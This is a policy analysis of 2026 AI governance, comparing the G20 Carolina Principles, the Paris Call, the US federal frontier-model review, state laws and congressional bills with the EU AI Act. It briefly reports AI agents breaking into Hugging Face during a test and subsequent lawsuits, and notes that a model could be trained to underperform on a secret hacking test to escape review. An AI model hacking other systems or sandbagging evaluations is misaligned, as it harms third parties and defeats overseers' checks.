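Before the meeting, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to regulate AI development, Geo News reported. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) saw this as a clever tactic. Washington was trying to stop other governments from creating bodies that could write rules, without proposing any rules of its own.

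Bloomberg reported that the Carolina Principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The Star ran the story as *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*. TechRepublic made a similar claim in its headline, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

The text contains no such clause. The closest passages are the first three aims on adoption, which favour existing rules and limit new ones to filling gaps. These aims don't cover the bodies that enforce the rules, so a government could follow all three and still create an AI regulator, for example to check frontier models that no existing agency knows how to test.

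The ministers also issued a longer statement, which the G20 members agreed at the same meeting. It has no clause against new regulators either, but it does warn that outdated or inflexible regulation can restrict innovation. TechRepublic described two other initiatives announced at the meeting, the AI Prosperity Objectives and the AI Prosperity Compact, as support for training and partnerships with companies, so they are unlikely to include a rule about regulators.

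The reports probably reflect what American officials wanted, or how they described the result. TechRepublic seems to have made a similar mistake about harm. It reported that the principles favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical risks, but the text doesn't make that distinction. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made it in his remarks at the event.

Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* also overstated the agreement by reporting that ministers had called on countries to refrain from regulations that would hinder innovation. But it quoted the actual aim on new regulation, so readers can see the difference. If Washington did ask for a ban on new regulators, the other members did not agree to put it in writing.

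### How the EU could endorse the principles

The wording let the EU sign the principles without changing its law. Each part opens with "We aim to", and the ministers wrote that governments should apply the principles flexibly. "Where appropriate" appears four times, and each government decides for itself what is appropriate, so the EU can conclude that sector rules are appropriate for lifts but inadequate for frontier models.

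In the longer statement, the ministers said they would build their "own sovereign policy frameworks", informed by the principles. American officials had good reason to want this language, since in New Delhi Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI. But the same language also leaves countries free to adopt strict rules, and it allows the EU to keep the AI Act.

The statement also uses some of the EU's vocabulary. It supports "sector-specific, risk-based approaches", and the EU has always described the AI Act as risk-based. The ministers used "human-centric" three times, and the opening article of the AI Act commits the EU to "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Both texts repeatedly refer to privacy, fundamental freedoms and existing legal frameworks.

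The statement leans clearly towards the American side in one sentence, where the ministers affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which AI models best meet their needs. That seems to leave little for a regulator to do. But the ministers also called for secure and trustworthy models, and the EU could argue that consumers can choose freely among models that meet its safety requirements.

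Virkkunen still seemed to be making her case. She told Bloomberg that governments should work together to prepare for risks such as the recent attacks by AI models. She also said it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries".

### Whether Washington won

The first American argument for calling the result a victory is that China and Russia endorsed the principles along with the EU, while Washington and Beijing were quarrelling over AI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the agreement "a historic moment of unity". Kratsios said that the G20 countries had recognised the economic value of flexible policies that promote innovation. Bloomberg also described the outcome as a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley.

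Stan pointed out that although the G20 can't compel anyone, national governments cite its language when they act at home. A finance ministry that opposes an expensive new AI law could quote the aim of filling gaps instead of duplicating existing protections. An official who wants the law would then have to explain which gap it fills. That is a reasonable question, and it moves the debate a little towards the American position.

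TechRepublic called the agreement "a fragile strategic detente, not an ideological alignment". It suggested that China signed for tactical reasons, because China and the US both gain from weak outside limits on their AI companies. It offered no direct evidence of China's motives, but it was right that members still disagree about oversight and safety. Canada, for example, had sent its delegation to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

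The unanimous agreement may also not cover every G20 member. The ministers described themselves in the principles as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill". South Africa, a founding member, has no place at the December leaders' summit, according to Menéndez's *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*.

Washington won support for its vocabulary and its preference for existing rules, but no commitment that would require another government to change its laws. The principles do not require the EU to repeal anything or Brazil to drop its bill. South Korea's decision in November to amend existing laws first fits the principles well, but there is no sign that they caused it.

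The next step is the G20 leaders' summit on 14 and 15 December, at a resort near Miami owned by President Trump's family (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). Bloomberg reported that leaders will consider formally adopting the principles there. Their approval would add political weight but would not make the principles binding.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that AI will top the agenda and that Britain wants to advance work on international AI standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). The G20 may therefore soon add to or replace the American wording on the subject.

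### The Paris Call and other calls for testing

On 21 September, 19 days after the ministers adopted the Carolina Principles, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

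That was close to the opposite of what the White House official had wanted from the G20. Yet representatives of several G20 members signed, including the leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany, Turkey's foreign minister, and Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission. They evidently did not think the Carolina Principles prevented them from signing. Tokayev also signed, although Kazakhstan's AI law has no separate duties for frontier models.

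Macron followed on 9 November with the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and they promise to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format.

The model makers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups promised to share warnings about serious incidents.

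Much of this resembles the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, which also cover testing, risk reduction and incident reports. A few promises, such as the shutdown mechanisms, are more specific than the Act. But the Paris Call has no fines and no authority to enforce it, and its wording has some of the same loopholes as the Carolina Principles. For example, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

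Published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

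According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements. That probably explains the extra governments, but it does not explain the missing company. The safest count is nine governments and at least nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also reported criticism from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so a company could test a model, find a serious danger and decide for itself that it was acceptable.

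Canada, France, Japan and Britain are G20 members that also backed the Paris Call. Governments can support both texts because the Carolina Principles mostly concern adopting technology, while the Paris Call covers a small number of powerful models. A country with light domestic law, such as Japan, can still want outside tests of frontier models.

### How much of the AI Act has spread

No country in the comparison has copied the whole AI Act. Brazil's senators came closest, but their bill was not yet law at the start of 2026. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan took parts of the EU's approach, and Japan took a different one. These five countries are a small sample, chosen because they have passed or seriously considered a general AI law. Most countries have no such law, so counting every country would make copying look rarer.

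Similar rules are also weak evidence of copying. A government may decide on its own to treat AI in hospitals differently from AI in video games. Bans on social scoring and harmful manipulation are a stronger sign, because they follow distinctive parts of the EU's list of banned practices. South Korea's threshold for powerful models suggests US influence instead. At 10²⁶ operations, it is ten times the EU's and matches the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked.

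The parts of the EU AI Act that spread most easily, such as risk tiers and labels, were those a legislature can write into law without setting up much to support them. Vietnam is an exception among the countries with laws in force, because it adopted conformity assessments before the EU's own had started for most high-risk AI. Large fines spread much less, perhaps because governments didn't want to deter companies from investing in AI.

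The timing makes it hard to attribute these choices to the American campaign. South Korea passed its law before Vance spoke in Paris, and Japan, Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed theirs before Krishnan and Kratsios spoke in New Delhi. The later laws may reflect American pressure, but they may equally reflect each government's own wish to attract AI companies. India will be a better test of American influence, because it planned a dedicated AI law after the G20 endorsed the American principles.

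## Whether the United States follows its own advice

In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios told other governments to update each sector's rules instead of putting safety at the centre of AI policy. By December, his own government was reviewing some frontier models before release and had agreed dates by which six companies would hire outside safety auditors. California had a binding law on frontier models, and New York's was weeks from taking effect.

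For most AI, federal practice still matches the advice. Congress has passed nothing like the AI Act, and the company in the earlier examples can sell its tool for ranking job applicants without first showing anything to a federal agency. Nearly all the doubtful cases concern frontier models.

### How the federal review works

The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. Until then, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the administration had mostly dismissed national security worries about AI and focused on overriding state laws.

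Some officials then began to talk publicly about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. Tech Policy Press reported that a draft order in May ruled this out but offered the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared the order would weaken America's lead, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

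The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review in four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
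3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of power grids and hospitals.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The order gives the government no power to block a release, even if it finds something dangerous. The order is also narrower than the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, because the classified test is about hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon might not be covered.

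### An unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details with developers. On 3 August the White House said the agencies had finished the framework on time, but would not describe it or name the companies that had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented the framework to selected companies the next day.

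Most of what is known comes from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, they said that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Open-weight models are exempt. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reported that officials told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models. The exemption is odd on security grounds, since a developer can withdraw a closed model after release but can't retrieve copies of an open one.

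Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that companies at the August meeting could not photograph or scan the document, so they have been relying on memory. The final version also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, a notable gap because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

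Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

It makes sense to keep the hacking test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape review. But this doesn't explain why the government should withhold the definitions, the timetable or the way it picks partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune (2026).

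The secrecy is also the clearest case of the administration not following its own advice. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that businesses adopt AI when they can predict the rules, and the Carolina Principles his government proposed to the G20 also favour clear, predictable rules. But a startup could not look up whether the American review covered its next model.

### What "voluntary" means

The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, so a company can refuse the review without breaking the law. Around the time he left office that month, Sriram Krishnan told the Financial Times that there would be no "FDA for AI", and the order's wording is consistent with that.

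OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed to Axios at the G20 meeting that the government had reviewed the company's Astra model. He said the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

Companies have good reasons to feel they have little choice about joining the voluntary review. Ten days after Trump signed the order, an export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. That directive was separate from the review, but any developer could see that officials had other ways to stop a release they disliked. The government is also a large customer.

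Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, described the order as voluntary in form but noted how many procedures it set up, including the classified tests and a government-managed review period. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Some in the industry worried instead that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework.

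Thierer's description is partly right. The pressure on the leading companies is real, but so far it rests on what the government could do to a company that refused, and no refusal has tested it. His complaint about arbitrariness is stronger. Unlike a company applying to the FDA, one that volunteers a model for review does not know what evidence it needs and cannot challenge the outcome in court, although it also cannot be formally rejected.

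### The September accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies, and the White House announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They promised internal controls on what their models can do, staff with the power to stop models from hacking into other systems, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress.

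Trump called the promises "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance used the occasion to promote the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

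The accord had no dates until early December. After a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the companies accepted these:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
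| End of December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on 31 December, receive no report for a year and still have kept its promise. Even so, the accord is more useful than it was in September because it now includes dates, and journalists and investors can see whether a company has missed one.

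### The argument over a new regulator

The administration has not settled who should oversee frontier AI. In *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, Curi (2026) reported that the Commerce Department and OSTP, Kratsios's office, were competing for control of AI policy while jointly hosting the G20 ministers. Commerce has most of the legal powers and runs both export controls and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. A source familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed OSTP as "thinkers". A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team."

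The June order suggests neither office won. The version Trump abandoned in May would have given CAISI a formal mandate. The version he signed gives the main decision to the NSA's director, and officials from Commerce and OSTP only advise on the design.

One proposal under debate in September was an AI body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage firms it oversees. It writes rules, inspects firms and fines them under the supervision of a federal agency, and most brokers have to join. An AI version could hire specialists at industry salaries and change its rules faster than Congress can change a law. But the largest companies could write rules that suited them, giving incumbents the kind of advantage Vance had warned about in Paris.

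David Sacks, who now advises Trump from outside the White House, opposed any new regulatory body for AI, whether in the United States or abroad. He told the G20 ministers by video that there was already "a thicket of laws that apply to AI". The administration as a whole was less consistent, since officials were discussing whether to set up a regulator at home while planning to press other G20 members not to create one.

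### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks
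- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

The law also protects employees who report dangers. A company that violates its own published framework breaks the law, although the law itself sets no safety standard. The attorney general can ask a court to impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

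New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

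These laws bind the leading American developers, which are based in California or do business there. The laws' main weakness is their narrow definition of an incident. Most of the events classed as critical under California's law involve death or injury, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which took up another organisation's time and compromised its security but injured nobody.

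Most other state legislation deals with narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions, according to IAPP. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which covered hiring tools, came closest to the EU's high-risk duties. Colorado legislators postponed the law before it took effect, as EU legislators did with the high-risk duties.

### The attempt to override state laws

The administration has tried to remove such laws since 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Krishnan, who had helped draft it, attended the signing and said it would protect companies from "onerous state laws", according to the Revolving Door Project.

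A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the states' laws stayed in force. But the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law, as the law firm Pillsbury noted.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override targeted laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explained, so it would have directly affected the California and New York laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far but thought the override made it worse than nothing.

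The case for an override, like the EU's case for a single AI Act, is persuasive when the central government offers a law to replace the local ones, but the administration had little to offer. Kratsios had spoken of a national framework, but IAPP reported in September that Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had "rendered obsolete" the House's earlier proposals.

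### The bills before Congress

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December there were three serious proposals on frontier models, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but none of them is law.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

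| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer and two colleagues, one of them a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards, even for internal use |
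| Unusual feature | Leaves the most to the verifiers | A full licensing system | Liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that a law with fixed technical rules would soon be out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wanted a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. But competition could weaken verification if developers choose the least demanding verifier. The government would have to check the verifiers closely to prevent that.

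The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would go beyond the EU AI Act, which does not require companies to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Hashim and his colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Thierer described the federal review in the same way, but he was criticising it, while Hashim and his colleagues were praising the bill.

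The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its measures for 18 months, and it is still a discussion draft. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so all three proposals will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

### Lawsuits after the Hugging Face break-in

American courts can act without a new AI law. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In an earlier class action in San Francisco, an advocacy group and a law firm alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law against computer fraud. They argued that the company could not excuse itself by pointing out that its agents had acted on their own.

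After the same kind of incident, the European Commission sent information requests in August that also went to companies that had not had a break-in, and those companies had to answer. California is suing one company after the event, but a court could order that company to pay for harm or change how it works, and the evidence may become public. Neither process had produced a penalty by early December.

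Lawsuits also leave companies unsure of what the law requires, a complaint American officials usually make about European regulation. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" when it filed to sell shares to the public.

### The American measures beside the AI Act

The table compares the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with the American measures that exist, leaving out the bills.

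| | EU AI Act | Federal review and September accord | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of closed models that the NSA's director designates; six companies under the accord | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Much the same developers as in California |
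| What they must disclose | Documentation and serious incidents to regulators; a public summary of training content | Nothing by law; the government may get access to the model | A public safety framework and model reports; critical incidents to the state | A public safety framework; incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| Who checks | The AI Office, which can test models | Federal agencies, and auditors the companies hire | No routine outside check | An office in the state's financial regulator |
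| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; possible recall | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €2 billion trains a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In Europe the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, so the developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law doesn't apply, because the model is below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The federal review might cover the model if it is very good at hacking, but the developer could decline the review.

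If the same developer trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and concealed a serious incident, the EU could fine it up to €60 million. At one dollar to the euro, California would have to prove 60 violations to reach the same sum. The American fines alone are too small to matter much to the largest companies, which would probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit.

### Similar guardrails or a different kind of rule

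Virkkunen argued in September that the two sides were ending up with similar safeguards, and a good deal of evidence supports her view. American rules or promises now cover testing before release, published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS saw signs of a consensus on requiring frontier developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, despite the political turn against regulation.

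But the similarity depends on counting federal and state measures together. Federal testing of models comes with no requirements, and California's disclosure rules don't include testing. A European regulator can test models, require disclosure and order a recall. The federal government also spent much of 2026 trying to get rid of the state laws that make the American system look most like Europe's.

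The White House rejects the comparison. After Trump signed the June order, it said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). On this view, asking a handful of companies to let security agencies check their models for dangerous hacking abilities has little in common with a law that also applies to hospitals, banks and employers. The government can also change or drop a voluntary scheme within weeks, whereas the EU had to pass an amendment to postpone its deadlines.

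That distinction is sound for the AI Act's high-risk duties. Someone can think the NSA should examine a model that can break into power grids and still think a firm with 60 employees should not need a CE mark. Nothing the federal government did in 2026 contradicts its advice on that point. The distinction is much weaker for the Act's model duties, which also apply to a small number of companies and were introduced by the EU for some of the same reasons.

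The American approach to frontier models would also be hard for most countries to follow. OpenAI cooperates with a government that has the NSA's expertise, controls exports of the company's products and can summon its chief executive to the White House. A country without that influence could invite the same companies to a voluntary review, but they could refuse much more easily.
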